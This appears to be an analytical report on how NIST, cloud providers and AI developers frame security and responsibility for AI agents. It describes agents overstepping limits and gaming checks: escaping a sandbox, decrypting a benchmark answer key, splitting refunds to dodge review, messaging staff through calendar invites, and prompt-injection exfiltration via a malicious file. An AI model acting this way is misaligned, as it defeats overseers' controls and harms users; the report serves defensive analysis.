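Anthropic says that cases like these don't fit the official US definition of a security incident, the FISMA definition that Microsoft also criticised. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide for security teams, uses the same definition. The definition covers events that endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law or of an organisation's policies on security or acceptable use.

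Anthropic quotes only the first part of the definition and gives two reasons why its examples don't meet it. First, the agents arguably had lawful authority, since users had granted them the access they used. Second, the harm often lies in what the agent did in the world, whereas the definition is about the state of data and systems.

The first reason applies to all three examples, but the second doesn't fit the emails very well. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) describe integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and deleting 526 emails that the user wanted to keep looks like improper destruction. That example falls outside the first part only because the user had authorised the agent to delete emails. The calendar message doesn't destroy any information and needn't reveal a secret.

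It is harder to judge whether the agent breached the confidentiality of the salaries. Anthropic sees no technical breach, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used. But the U.S. Code defines confidentiality as preserving "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and the employer had restricted access to the HR system, presumably to keep information like salaries private.

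Under the second part of the definition, the calendar message and the salaries would both be incidents, regardless of the agents' permissions, if the employer had a written policy that agents may not message staff or work out anyone's pay. Anthropic's examples don't mention any such policy, so as written, none of them clearly meets the definition. A customer could cover more of these cases by writing policies about results instead of tools, such as a rule that agents may not message staff by any route. The security team could then treat the calendar message as an incident, although the policy wouldn't stop the agent from sending it.

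A security team is unlikely to think of these cases without such a policy. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of incidents, including ransomware and phishing, and all involve an attacker.

### What NIST's documents leave out

Anthropic sees the same assumption throughout NIST's guidance, that harm comes either from an outside attacker or from a person who deliberately misuses the system. The documents Anthropic cites largely support this reading. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set aside failures that need no adversary, and a footnote in NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) excludes accidental harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an advocacy group, pointed out the gap in that draft a year before Anthropic did, though it accepted that one document can't cover every risk.

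The missing guidance isn't easy to find elsewhere. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides by Vassilev (2025), separates adversarial risks from inherent ones, such as errors and hallucinations, and refers readers to other standards for the inherent ones. The first it lists is NIST's profile on developing AI models securely. But that profile doesn't cover deployment, so it wouldn't help a shop whose agent is already answering complaints.

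One NIST document briefly treated the agent itself as a source of risk. According to Anthropic, the April 2024 draft of NIST's generative AI profile listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems among its risks. The final version, three months later, dropped both and kept only problems in how people relate to AI, such as relying on it too much.

Anthropic calls harm by the agent itself "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. It wants NIST to provide a shared vocabulary for describing these failures so that people can compare and measure them. It doesn't want a strict test, because whether an action was a failure depends on what the user meant and what happened afterwards. The request is modest for a problem this central, and it suits Anthropic, which argues against prescriptive rules in the same reply.

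### Unintended means and deliberate misalignment

Of the three examples, the deleted emails were a model error, or perhaps just the result of an ambiguous request. The calendar message and salary examples show misalignment, because the agents used means that nobody intended.

None of the three is deliberate misalignment. Anthropic describes the agents as pursuing the user's stated goal, and doesn't suggest that they knew they were breaking a rule or tried to hide anything. An agent without email might assume the tool is missing rather than prohibited, and look for another way to deliver its message.

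It would be different if the employer had told the agent not to contact a certain colleague, and the agent had put its message in a meeting invitation because nobody checks those. The log would show the same edit in both cases. A clearer instruction would probably be enough for the first agent, but it might not be for the second, which had already disregarded an instruction.

Anthropic studies deliberate misalignment elsewhere, in experiments on its models and in a risk report that the evaluation group METR has reviewed. In its reply to CAISI, Anthropic mentions its tests of sabotage by models only as a measure of whether models recognise consequential actions and whether monitors catch the ones the models miss. It says the results so far show "meaningful but incomplete coverage".

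### Limiting the damage

In the reply, Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the tools, the harness and the environment, as it did in its post on trustworthy agents. Anthropic says that most security testing concentrates on the model, although the harness and environment largely determine what happens when the model fails. A prompt injection that fools a model in a sealed sandbox with few tools may do very little, but it may give the attacker passwords if the same model has access to a password store. Anthropic therefore wants customers to ask how much damage a compromised model could do, as well as whether somebody could compromise it.

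Each layer has its own controls, and they would help with the three examples in different ways:

| Layer | Controls Anthropic describes | Possible effect in the three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training to ask when unsure and to pause before irreversible actions | The agent might check before deleting 538 emails |
| Tools | Fewer tools, and less reach within each one | The employer could remove the power to delete emails or edit invitations |
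| Harness | Logs and checks on what the agent does | Staff could find out what had happened |
| Environment | Limits on files and network access | The employer could keep offer letters out of reach |

Most of these controls require someone to foresee the problem. An employer that wanted to stop the agent from messaging staff would have to realise that a meeting description can carry a message. Narrower limits also make an agent less useful. Anthropic accepts that a general assistant needs broader access than an agent with one job, and that a customer who allows this access must rely more on the other layers.

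Anthropic mostly argues for limits as a defence against attack. Its goal is an environment in which "even a compromised agent cannot take catastrophic action". The reasoning applies equally to an uncompromised agent, but none of the three examples is a catastrophe, and each could happen within limits that a customer considered tight.

### How often Claude asks

As one control in the model layer, Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it isn't sure what the user wants. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than double the rate on the simplest ones. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. As tasks get more complex, Claude's questions increase faster than users' interruptions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude is at least partly aware of its own uncertainty.

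The figure comes from the research behind Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which warns against overstating the result. Claude may not stop at the right moments, and some of its questions may be unnecessary. The product's design also affects how often Claude stops. Plan Mode, a Claude Code setting in which the agent proposes a plan before changing any files, may have affected the result too. The research on clarification covers only Claude Code, which people overwhelmingly use for programming, and Claude itself classified the data.

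Anthropic also looked at why Claude stops. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. These last two kinds of question, which might have saved the 526 emails, made up about a quarter of the stops.

The 16.4% figure doesn't measure how often Claude should have asked and didn't. An agent is unlikely to ask if it is confident that it has understood the request about the emails, or if it is hiding something. Showing the user a plan, which Anthropic also recommends, might work better for the emails if the plan included the number to be deleted, because a user who expected to delete 12 would probably notice if the number were 538.

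### The guides for customers

CAISI had already raised misaligned objectives before Anthropic replied, so Anthropic's own guides are better evidence of which risks it chooses to tell customers about.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a guide for security leaders. It warns that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from "misusing legitimate permissions", a phrase that could describe all three examples. But the threats it then lists are all attacks: poisoned tools and memories, prompt injection, compromised supply chains, and the abuse of identities and privileges. A reader would probably conclude that an agent misuses its permissions when somebody has tricked it.

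Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an undated post (version of 27 May 2026), is much more direct. It divides the risks into misuse by users, attacks by outsiders, and "model misbehavior", in which an agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

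This post describes real incidents. Claude has escaped from a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and, in a third case, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The last incident is hard to attribute to a missing rule, because people encrypt answer keys to keep them from test takers. But Anthropic doesn't say what instructions Claude had or whether it tried to hide what it did, so the case doesn't establish deliberate misalignment.

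The post also explains why Anthropic relies less on human approval than it used to. Users accepted about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, though the rate could be reasonable if most of the requests were harmless. It has since added an auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands in the user's place. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of "overeager" actions. Because the rest get through, Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

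Most of the failures that the post examines in detail are attacks, but one attack resembles the calendar example. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run. An outside party reported an attack in which a malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's files to that service using the attacker's key. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved, and the files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. It now blocks requests that carry any key except Cowork's own. An agent could also find an unwanted use for an approved address without an attacker's help, just as the agent in the reply found one for meeting invitations.

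In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, similarly advises security chiefs to ask four questions about any proposed agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do "if it is misaligned", and whether the security team can see what it does. He compares an agent drifting from its owner's intent to an insider attack. He cites a report that organisations take an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and considers responses measured in days too slow for agents.

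The question about damage prompts customers to consider misalignment, but Clinton's advice on untrusted content could lead them to overlook it. He says that if an agent reads no untrusted content, the agent-specific risk is "near zero" and the customer should move quickly. But the calendar message didn't depend on untrusted content, so an agent that read only its own company's calendars could be approved quickly under this advice and still send the message.

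Something like this happened with an agent that Anthropic built to help with its own security incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report. When Clinton and his team reviewed it, they found no untrusted content, and the worst outcome they could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted Slack channel. In November 2025 they moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else.

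During an incident, the upgraded agent found the cause before the person responsible arrived. It reasoned that it had done what it was asked to do, and considered fixing the problem as well. It couldn't change the code, so it used Slack to ask an agent that could to write the fix. A person reviewed the change before it went into production.

The agent's permission to post messages had let it bring about something that its other permissions ruled out. This time the result was welcome, and Anthropic now regularly has agents work together like this during incidents. Clinton concludes that customers should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on assumptions about what current models can't do. He also says the case shows that controls work. They did here, but the most important one, code review, applied to the other agent's work.

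Clinton also recommends removing dangerous actions from an agent's tools, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them, or search records but not delete them. He warns that an agent with access to a browser or a command line may still be able to delete the records another way. The shop would face a similar problem if it stopped its refund agent from paying new cards but still let it change the card on a shopper's account.

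The incident agent didn't hide its plan, which was in its written reasoning, and it made its request in a Slack channel where people could see it. Clinton gives this as one reason they could supervise the agent. His comparison with an insider attack would also cover an agent that avoided such channels, but he gives no example of one.

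## Which risks are left to the customer

Cloud companies were dividing security work with their customers long before AI agents existed. A provider's published division of these duties is called a shared responsibility model. Under AWS's model, AWS handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. If the shop keeps its order database on an AWS server, AWS has to keep burglars out of the building and other customers out of the shop's part of the machine, while the shop has to decide who can open the database. If an employee leaves it readable by anyone on the internet, the data leaks even though AWS has done its part.

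The customer is responsible for less as the provider runs more of the system. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the shop rents a machine and maintains the software on it. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also maintains the operating system, and the shop supplies the application. With software as a service (SaaS), the shop uses a finished program, such as web email. But according to Microsoft's explanation of the cloud model (version of April 2026), customers are always responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management.

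SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) reports that early customers often thought AWS would safeguard whatever they put in the cloud. The division of responsibility can still be hard to apply. Trent's *The Shared Responsibility Model Is a Shared Blame Model* (2026) argues that default settings and the many ways to combine services make secure configuration difficult even for competent teams. When something breaks, the provider can say the fault lies in the customer's half, and the customer has to pay for repairs and answer to regulators.

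### From rented servers to rented models

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model (June 2026 version) divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer connects it to data and other software, and the usage layer covers what people do with the application. Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks".

The shop's share therefore depends on what it buys. If it used a finished assistant such as Copilot, it would mainly have to train its staff, control access and look after its data. If it built the refund agent on a model that Microsoft hosts, it would also have to secure the application. If it ran its own model on rented machines, it would have to secure the model too, as described in a Microsoft e-book. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they require the least expertise.

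This works well for jobs like patching a server, but it is less clear who "performs" a model's behaviour. Microsoft asks for a filter at the platform layer to catch harmful instructions and content, and a second safety system at the application layer to protect against malicious activity. Neither would help much if the agent refunded the wrong kettle after an honest complaint. In slides from 2026, Microsoft does list "misbehavior & malfunction" among the risks of agents, and says that an organisation's responsibilities vary with the type of AI service it uses.

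The April explanation of the cloud model also makes customers responsible for mitigating prompt injection. A customer such as a shop can limit how much a fooled agent can pay, but only the company that trains the AI model can make it more resistant to prompt injection.

Microsoft also has a separate "AI agent shared responsibility model". Microsoft's November 2026 security guidance for Azure in China refers readers to it for the division of duties on autonomous agents, but the May version on Microsoft's main documentation site mentions only the general AI model. Azure customers should look for the agent model too, because it may assign duties that the general one leaves open.

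AWS mostly applies its existing division of responsibility to agents. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (version of July 2026) says that the customer's share depends on the service it uses, the sensitivity of its data, its own requirements and the law, but lists no duties specific to agents. An AWS event notice describes AgentCore as securing "the model and runtime side", but the controls it lists are identity, authorisation, credentials, session isolation and observability. These limit what a model can reach and record what it does, without changing how it decides.

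Google Cloud divides responsibility for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (version of June 2026) in a similar way. Google protects the infrastructure and the platform, while the customer manages access, secures its own applications, monitors them for incidents and complies with the law. Google also releases new versions of its prebuilt containers and machine images when it finds vulnerabilities, and the customer must make sure it uses the new versions. The page describes no similar arrangement for a new version of a model that behaves differently from the old one.

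### The transparency note for Foundry agents

Microsoft is more specific in the June 2026 version of its transparency note for Foundry Agent Service, the part of Foundry that runs agents. It tells customers that they are responsible for complying with all laws and safety standards that apply to the agents they create. It also urges them to think carefully before using agents for irreversible or highly consequential actions, and gives "the ability to make financial transactions" as an example, which would cover the shop's refund agent.

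The note only advises customers to "consider" mandatory human review for critical tasks, and says they should make sure that a person can easily intervene. Microsoft also recommends testing whether an agent identifies what the user wants, picks the right tools and sticks to its assigned task. The shop could use those tests to measure how often its agent confuses two kettles.

The language on outside tools is much firmer. Microsoft says it did not create, test or verify any third-party service that a customer connects to an agent, and has "no responsibility to you or others" for the customer's use of it. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, says that using third-party servers, agents, code and some outside models is "at your own risk". Jesse Liberty's *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's safety guidance for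 the toolkit, says developers are also responsible for validating inputs and configuring tools appropriately.

The transparency note leaves the most risk to customers with the Browser Automation Tool, which lets an agent use websites without human intervention. Microsoft warns that "errors in judgment by the AI", as well as malicious or confusing text on a web page, may lead the agent to carry out unintended commands that could compromise personal, financial or company accounts. By using the tool, customers acknowledge that they "bear responsibility and liability" for any use of it and for any agents they create with it.

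Suppose the shop's agent used this tool to enter refunds on a payment company's website, and paid the wrong shopper because the model misread a name. Under that clause the shop would bear the loss, even if it had configured everything correctly. Microsoft's note does acknowledge that the model can cause this kind of harm without an attacker. It also says that it can be hard to trace why an agent made a decision, and recommends that customers log prompts, model steps and tool calls so they can reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

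Microsoft divides responsibility in a similar way for Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents. SoftwareOne (2026), a software and cloud services company, says Microsoft provides the tools for monitoring, policy enforcement and audit, while the business decides what its agents may do and "owns the outcomes of agent actions taken under human authority". SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but not settled. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that starts itself at night is acting under human authority, and if so, whose. According to Microsoft's documentation, Agent 365 "doesn't enforce runtime behavior", so a customer needs other controls to block a bad action as it happens.

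### Nine duties, three cloud providers

Incident response is divided between provider and customer as it is in the rest of the cloud. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* (version of August 2026), AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service, and the customer responds to incidents on its own side. If a shop's refund agent paid the wrong person while Bedrock was working normally, the shop would have to respond.

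The three cloud providers divide nine duties as follows. "Advice" means a provider recommends something to customers without formally assigning it. "Not assigned" means that neither the documents described above nor Google's list of risks in SAIF assigns the duty to either side, though a contract or another document might.

| Duty | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
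| Model behaviour | Not assigned | Microsoft filters harmful content on its hosted services; mistaken actions not assigned in general | Customer, for rogue actions |
| Model updates | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Tool vetting | Not assigned | Customer, for third-party tools | Not assigned |
| Human approval | Advice to the customer | Advice to the customer | Customer, as a control on rogue actions |
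| Monitoring | Each side responds to incidents in its own part | Advice to the customer to log what agents do | Google for the platform, customer for its applications |
| Legal compliance | Customer, for its own use | Customer, for its own agents | Each side, for its own part |
| Loss caused by an agent's action | Not assigned | Customer, for the browser tool and third-party services | Not assigned |

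A duty that nobody has assigned usually falls to the customer, because the customer loses the money or data and deals with the public. For example, a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had misstated its policy on bereavement fares. A company in that position might try to recover the money from its software supplier, but the outcome would depend on their contract.

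OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell models, and their security guidance divides the work less formally. Both accept some of the work on model behaviour. OpenAI monitors for misalignment, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure. They leave permissions and approvals to the customer. Who pays when a model misbehaves anyway depends on their commercial terms, which a large customer may be able to negotiate but a small one probably can't.

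### Adding the model's maker

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founding members included all five providers, treats the company that trained the model as a separate party in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework splits an AI system into five layers and calls for "exactly one accountable party" for each component. It makes model providers responsible for testing a model's security, safety and performance, documenting its intended use, and publishing information about new versions and vulnerabilities. The framework isn't binding, but it addresses model updates, which the cloud providers' documents leave open.

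CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application's developer for checking inputs and restricting access to the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot can access and having a plan for incidents. CoSAI says that without this division of accountability, each party blames another.

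In this example, four parties are accountable for one leak, each for a different component. That would help them work out what to repair, but not how to divide a $900 loss, because CoSAI doesn't say how much each failure contributed.

The division of responsibility is also easier to apply to an attack than to an agent's mistake. When the refund agent picks the wrong kettle, the platform has kept other customers out, and the developer's checks have confirmed that the order exists and the price is right. The most relevant duty is the model provider's, which is to validate safety and performance. But a provider can test a model thoroughly and still release one that occasionally confuses two items, and CoSAI sets no error rate at which the provider would have failed in that duty.

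SiliconANGLE proposes replacing the question of who secures what with four others: who decides what an agent can do, who can stop it, who holds proof of its actions, and who bears the cost. For a refund agent that uses OpenAI's models, the shop decides what the agent can do and can stop it, though OpenAI can sometimes stop it too. The proof is split between the shop, which has the payment log, and OpenAI, which has the model's full reasoning. The question of who bears the cost has the least to do with engineering, and a permission system can't determine the answer.

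### Who can act on each risk

A sensible division would give each duty to someone who can carry it out. The shop can easily handle permissions. It doesn't need to know how the model works to stop its agent from reading the payroll or paying more than an order cost.

The shop can refuse to connect a tool, but it may not have anyone who can judge whether the tool's code is safe. The tool's maker can inspect the code, and a cloud platform could test popular tools once for thousands of customers. Microsoft's disclaimer leaves each customer to check tools separately or not at all.

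The shop has few options for dealing with the model itself. It can test the model, restrict it, switch to another or stop using it, but it can't look at the training data, see which behaviour the developer rewarded, or retrain a model it only rents.

The shop would also struggle to diagnose a problem. If the payment log showed three $80 refunds on a $240 order, the shop couldn't tell from the log whether the agent had misread the $100 approval limit or knowingly avoided it. The shop could replay the complaint a hundred times with a clearer instruction. If the agent stopped splitting refunds, a misreading would be the likelier explanation, but not a certain one, because a model may behave differently when a situation resembles a test. If the agent kept splitting them, the shop would know that the clearer instruction hadn't worked, but not why.

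If the agent misread its instructions, the shop needs better instructions and perhaps a better check. If it knowingly avoided review, it might do so in other ways too, so the shop would want to recheck everything else the agent had done and tell the model's developer. The developer could then look for the same behaviour in its own tests and change the training, neither of which the shop can do.

Updates raise the same problem. When Anthropic moved its incident agent to a newer Claude model and changed nothing else, the agent began enlisting another agent to write fixes. A customer can test a new model before switching, and can often stay on the old one until the provider retires it, but only the developer knows what changed in training. New models can also bring new settings. Securosis, a security research firm, says AWS released new models on Bedrock with a data-retention setting that a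 single call switches for a whole account. Securosis accepts that the customer is responsible for that setting but objects that AWS gave no warning. Lawyers and compliance staff therefore had no time to consider the choice before the models arrived.

### What a system card can tell the shop

A system card gives customers some of the information they can't collect themselves. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, less than half Sol's rate, so a customer choosing between them could reasonably prefer Astra. A customer who planned to rely on reading the model's thinking would also learn from the card that Astra is less likely to reveal misconduct in its reasoning, and would know to add other checks.

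But the shop handles refunds, and OpenAI's employees were writing software. If the same rate applied to an agent that answers 400 complaints a day, the shop could expect one such incident every four days. The shop can't know whether the rate applies, because its instructions and tools differ from the ones OpenAI used to test the model. Even an accurate rate for refunds wouldn't show whether the three $80 payments were such an incident.

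For that, the shop would need things a system card doesn't contain, such as tests on its own agent and help interpreting a particular case. It might also want to know what other customers have seen. One strange refund is hard to interpret, but a provider that had seen the same pattern at fifty shops could investigate it as a fault in the model.

A customer who buys a finished agent may have less information about its protections. *Copilot Agents*, an entry in the AI Agent Index hosted by MIT, records "None found" for both technical guardrails and sandboxing. Microsoft may still have such protections, and it documents guardrails for agents built in Foundry. But the entry suggests that a buyer would have trouble comparing one product's protections with another's.

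European rules put more of this work on the companies that train models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025, and all five providers signed it. One risk it covers is loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment with human intent and evasion of human oversight among the possible causes. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for this risk, decide before release whether it is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. This gives the assessment to the party that can carry it out, but the full report goes to the regulator, and the code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The code also focuses on large-scale harm, so a developer could comply fully without studying how its model handles a $240 refund.

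### "You're the expert"

Google Cloud justifies leaving legal duties to customers by telling them, "You're the expert in the security and regulatory requirements for your business". The same argument supports letting customers set permissions. Only the shop knows that refunds above $100 need a second look, or that it lets regular customers return things late. If a provider set one refund limit for every business, it would block ordinary refunds at a furniture shop and allow excessive ones at a bakery. To set a suitable limit for each business, it would have to learn far more about its customers than most of them would like.

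This argument is good for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do, but much weaker for judging how a model is likely to behave. The provider knows more about the model's behavior because it has the training records and test results, and can sometimes see how the model behaves for many customers at once. Google makes the businesses that build with a model responsible for rogue actions, and this makes more sense for limiting those actions than for addressing the model's tendency to attempt them.

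IBM researchers make the opposite case in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026). After testing two proprietary agent products in 2025, they concluded that AI developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who can't fully assess the risks. One team had told them that users who marked a software problem for the agent to work on were consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the researchers had shown that an attacker could hide instructions from the person consenting. By the team's reasoning, the shop clerk who passed a complaint to the agent would be consenting to the $900 payment requested in white text.

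Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made security tools, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call. They don't think training everyone in security is the answer, because agents have become too complicated for typical developers as well as typical users.

Providers already sell some of these protections. AgentCore runs each agent in its own virtual machine, and Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code. A shop with no security staff is much better off using these than building its own, but it would still have to write the refund rules itself. SoftwareOne says shared responsibility works in the cloud because businesses understand their duties and have built the internal capabilities to carry them out. The shop could likewise learn to write better refund rules, but practice would not let it see how someone else's model was trained.

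## Where the five providers agree and differ, and what outside lists of risks add

All five providers warn customers about prompt injection and model error, and all offer controls for both. Their guidance differs more on models tampered with before delivery, agents that knowingly get around their controls, and problems that can arise when several agents work together.

In the table below, "named with a control" means that a company describes the risk and offers a control that would limit it, even one designed for another purpose. "Named only" means that the company describes the risk but offers no such control. "Not found" means that the risk does not appear in the company's documents described above, though it might appear in others. "Misuse of permitted means" is harm an agent does with access it properly holds, such as messaging someone through a calendar invitation.

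| Provider | Prompt injection | Backdoored models | Model error | Misuse of permitted means | Deliberate misalignment | Failures among several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Named with a control | Named only, as a supply chain risk | Named with a control | Named with a control | Not found, but close | Not found |
| Microsoft | Named with a control | Named with a control | Named with a control | Named with a control | Not found, but close | Named with a control |
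| Google | Named with a control | Named only, as data poisoning | Named with a control | Named with a control | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI | Named with a control | Not found | Named with a control | Named with a control | Named with a control | Not found |
| Anthropic | Named with a control | Not found | Named with a control | Named with a control | Named only | Named only |

The entries for deliberate misalignment depend on how strictly one reads the guidance. AWS warns about agents that disable human oversight, and Microsoft warns about a model that finds reasons to skip a review, but neither says that the model knowingly breaks a rule. OpenAI's system card covers an agent that disguises an action to bypass a security control, and OpenAI monitors some customers' agents for this behavior. Anthropic tests its models for sabotage but doesn't offer customers a control aimed at it.

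Providers may say little about backdoors because they trust the models they train themselves, but that wouldn't explain the gap at AWS, which also offers other companies' models. Microsoft has the most specific control, a method for detecting backdoors in open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run). The Frontier Model Forum (2026) links to that method in its reply to CAISI and cites research showing that a backdoor may respond to variations on its trigger phrase. If so, an honest shopper could conceivably set one off by accident.

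Anthropic instead writes about tampered tools. A tool on someone else's server may be harmless when a customer approves it but later return manipulated results, whereas a locally installed tool stays at a version the customer can inspect. Anthropic keeps a directory of connectors it has reviewed and advises customers to try other connectors in a sandbox first.

### The threat model they share

The five companies broadly agree that an outsider may trick the agent through prompt injection, or the model may make a mistake on its own, and that either could harm the customer's money, data or accounts. No provider expects to fix the model completely, so the customer has to limit what the agent can reach, have a person approve the most serious actions, and keep logs.

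This threat model mostly assumes that the agent is trying to do its job. Only OpenAI has built a control for customers that looks for signs that it isn't, and that control doesn't cover every way of connecting to OpenAI's models.

The companies' recommendations also tend to match their products. AWS recommends a security box and sells the parts to build one, while Microsoft recommends agent identities and sells a directory to store them. The advice may still be good, but the agreement between providers is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. Wallsten and Oh Lam raise a related concern about the replies to CAISI. Several companies want NIST to build its guidance on their own approach to agent identity, and the company whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage.

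### Whether a prompt counts as a control

AWS doesn't accept instructions to a model as a security control, and many others who replied to CAISI took a similar view. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, commenters explicitly rejected the idea that "the model will refuse". They also report that two research groups cited attacks that got past defences against injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) more than 90% of the time. These were adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a defence and adjusts to it.

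Prompts look much more effective in OpenAI's office tests, where a written confirmation policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. But those tests didn't include an attacker who kept trying new wording until something worked, and a prompt that prevents many honest mistakes can still fail against such an attacker.

A prompt may even be the best control for mistakes that no spending limit can prevent, such as refunding the wrong $38 kettle. AWS's rule makes sense for any loss the shop can't afford. But a shop that took the rule as a reason to write careless instructions would get more wrong refunds.

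The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises giving agents both explicit "do-not-do" rules and constraints that they can't override. The Frontier Model Forum also wants to combine deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", which is close to Google's two layers.

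### Who decides when to ask a person

None of the five providers wants people to approve every action indefinitely. AWS tells federal agencies to start that way but warns against continuing. Anthropic says that if every action needs approval, "the person might as well do the task directly". The providers disagree more about who or what should decide which actions need approval.

Microsoft wants code to decide. Anthropic keeps approval of individual actions as a backstop, but argues that a model's own questions can work better than blanket approval requests because they are specific to the situation. Anthropic concedes that a model often can't identify what makes an action consequential in a particular business.

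The two methods catch different problems. Code can reliably hold a $240 refund for review, but it would let through a $38 refund even when the shopper's complaint could refer to either of two kettles. The model might flag that ambiguity. But the shop can't rely on the model to request review if the model is avoiding it, so Microsoft's method is safer for actions with serious consequences.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to approve an action with moderate stakes, and a person to also approve one with high stakes. This could catch random errors, but agents that run on the same model may share a misunderstanding, so three approvals might not be much better than one.

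Approval also depends on what the person can see. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, another reply to CAISI, warn that a request labelled "Update customer record" may conceal direct changes to a production database. If several agents share a job, one approval may cover a payment, a database change and a notification, each by a different agent. Asking about each step brings back approval fatigue, since one operation by five agents can produce five requests. They also warn about systems that approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could submit a request with a two-hour limit on a Friday evening, and it would be approved before anyone saw it on Monday.

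### Whether harm without an attacker is a security matter

Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that the official definition of a security incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Google avoids this problem because it defines rogue actions by their result. OpenAI discusses misaligned agents mostly in its safety reports rather than in its security advice.

Another option is to stretch the existing terms. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adapted from the AI search company Perplexity's reply to CAISI, does this. It counts any unintended change to a system's behaviour, decisions or actions, including financial transfers, as a loss of integrity. Under that definition, refunding the wrong kettle would be an integrity violation even if every record in the shop's database was accurate.

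Li and colleagues attribute failures without an adversary to model errors, flawed logic or configuration, badly built tools and infrastructure faults. For example, a system that recovers from a crash may repeat its last action, so the shop could pay the same $38 refund twice. Li and colleagues don't list a model pursuing its own aim among the causes.

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) created a separate category, the "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which the document uses where earlier NIST documents say AI. An SI control incident is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, provided that these define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The policies may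 be "explicit or implicit".

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent follows a prompt injection or a backdoor, the agencies consider its action instructed, so they don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

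This definition fits some of the earlier examples better than others. An agent that splits a $240 refund to avoid review has compromised the shop's approval rule, so it qualifies if the action is significant enough. The agent that sent a message through a calendar invitation could qualify too, because the employer's decision to withhold email access might count as an implicit policy. But the agent that deleted 538 emails was following a defensible reading of its instruction, and no policy prohibited the deletion. The wrong-kettle refund probably wouldn't qualify either.

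The definition therefore covers unintended means better than it covers ordinary mistakes. It also doesn't require proof of what the model knew, so a security team could record the three $80 payments as an incident and investigate the reason afterwards.

However, NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They say only that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, like the shop. The practices are voluntary and don't change the official definition of a cybersecurity incident.

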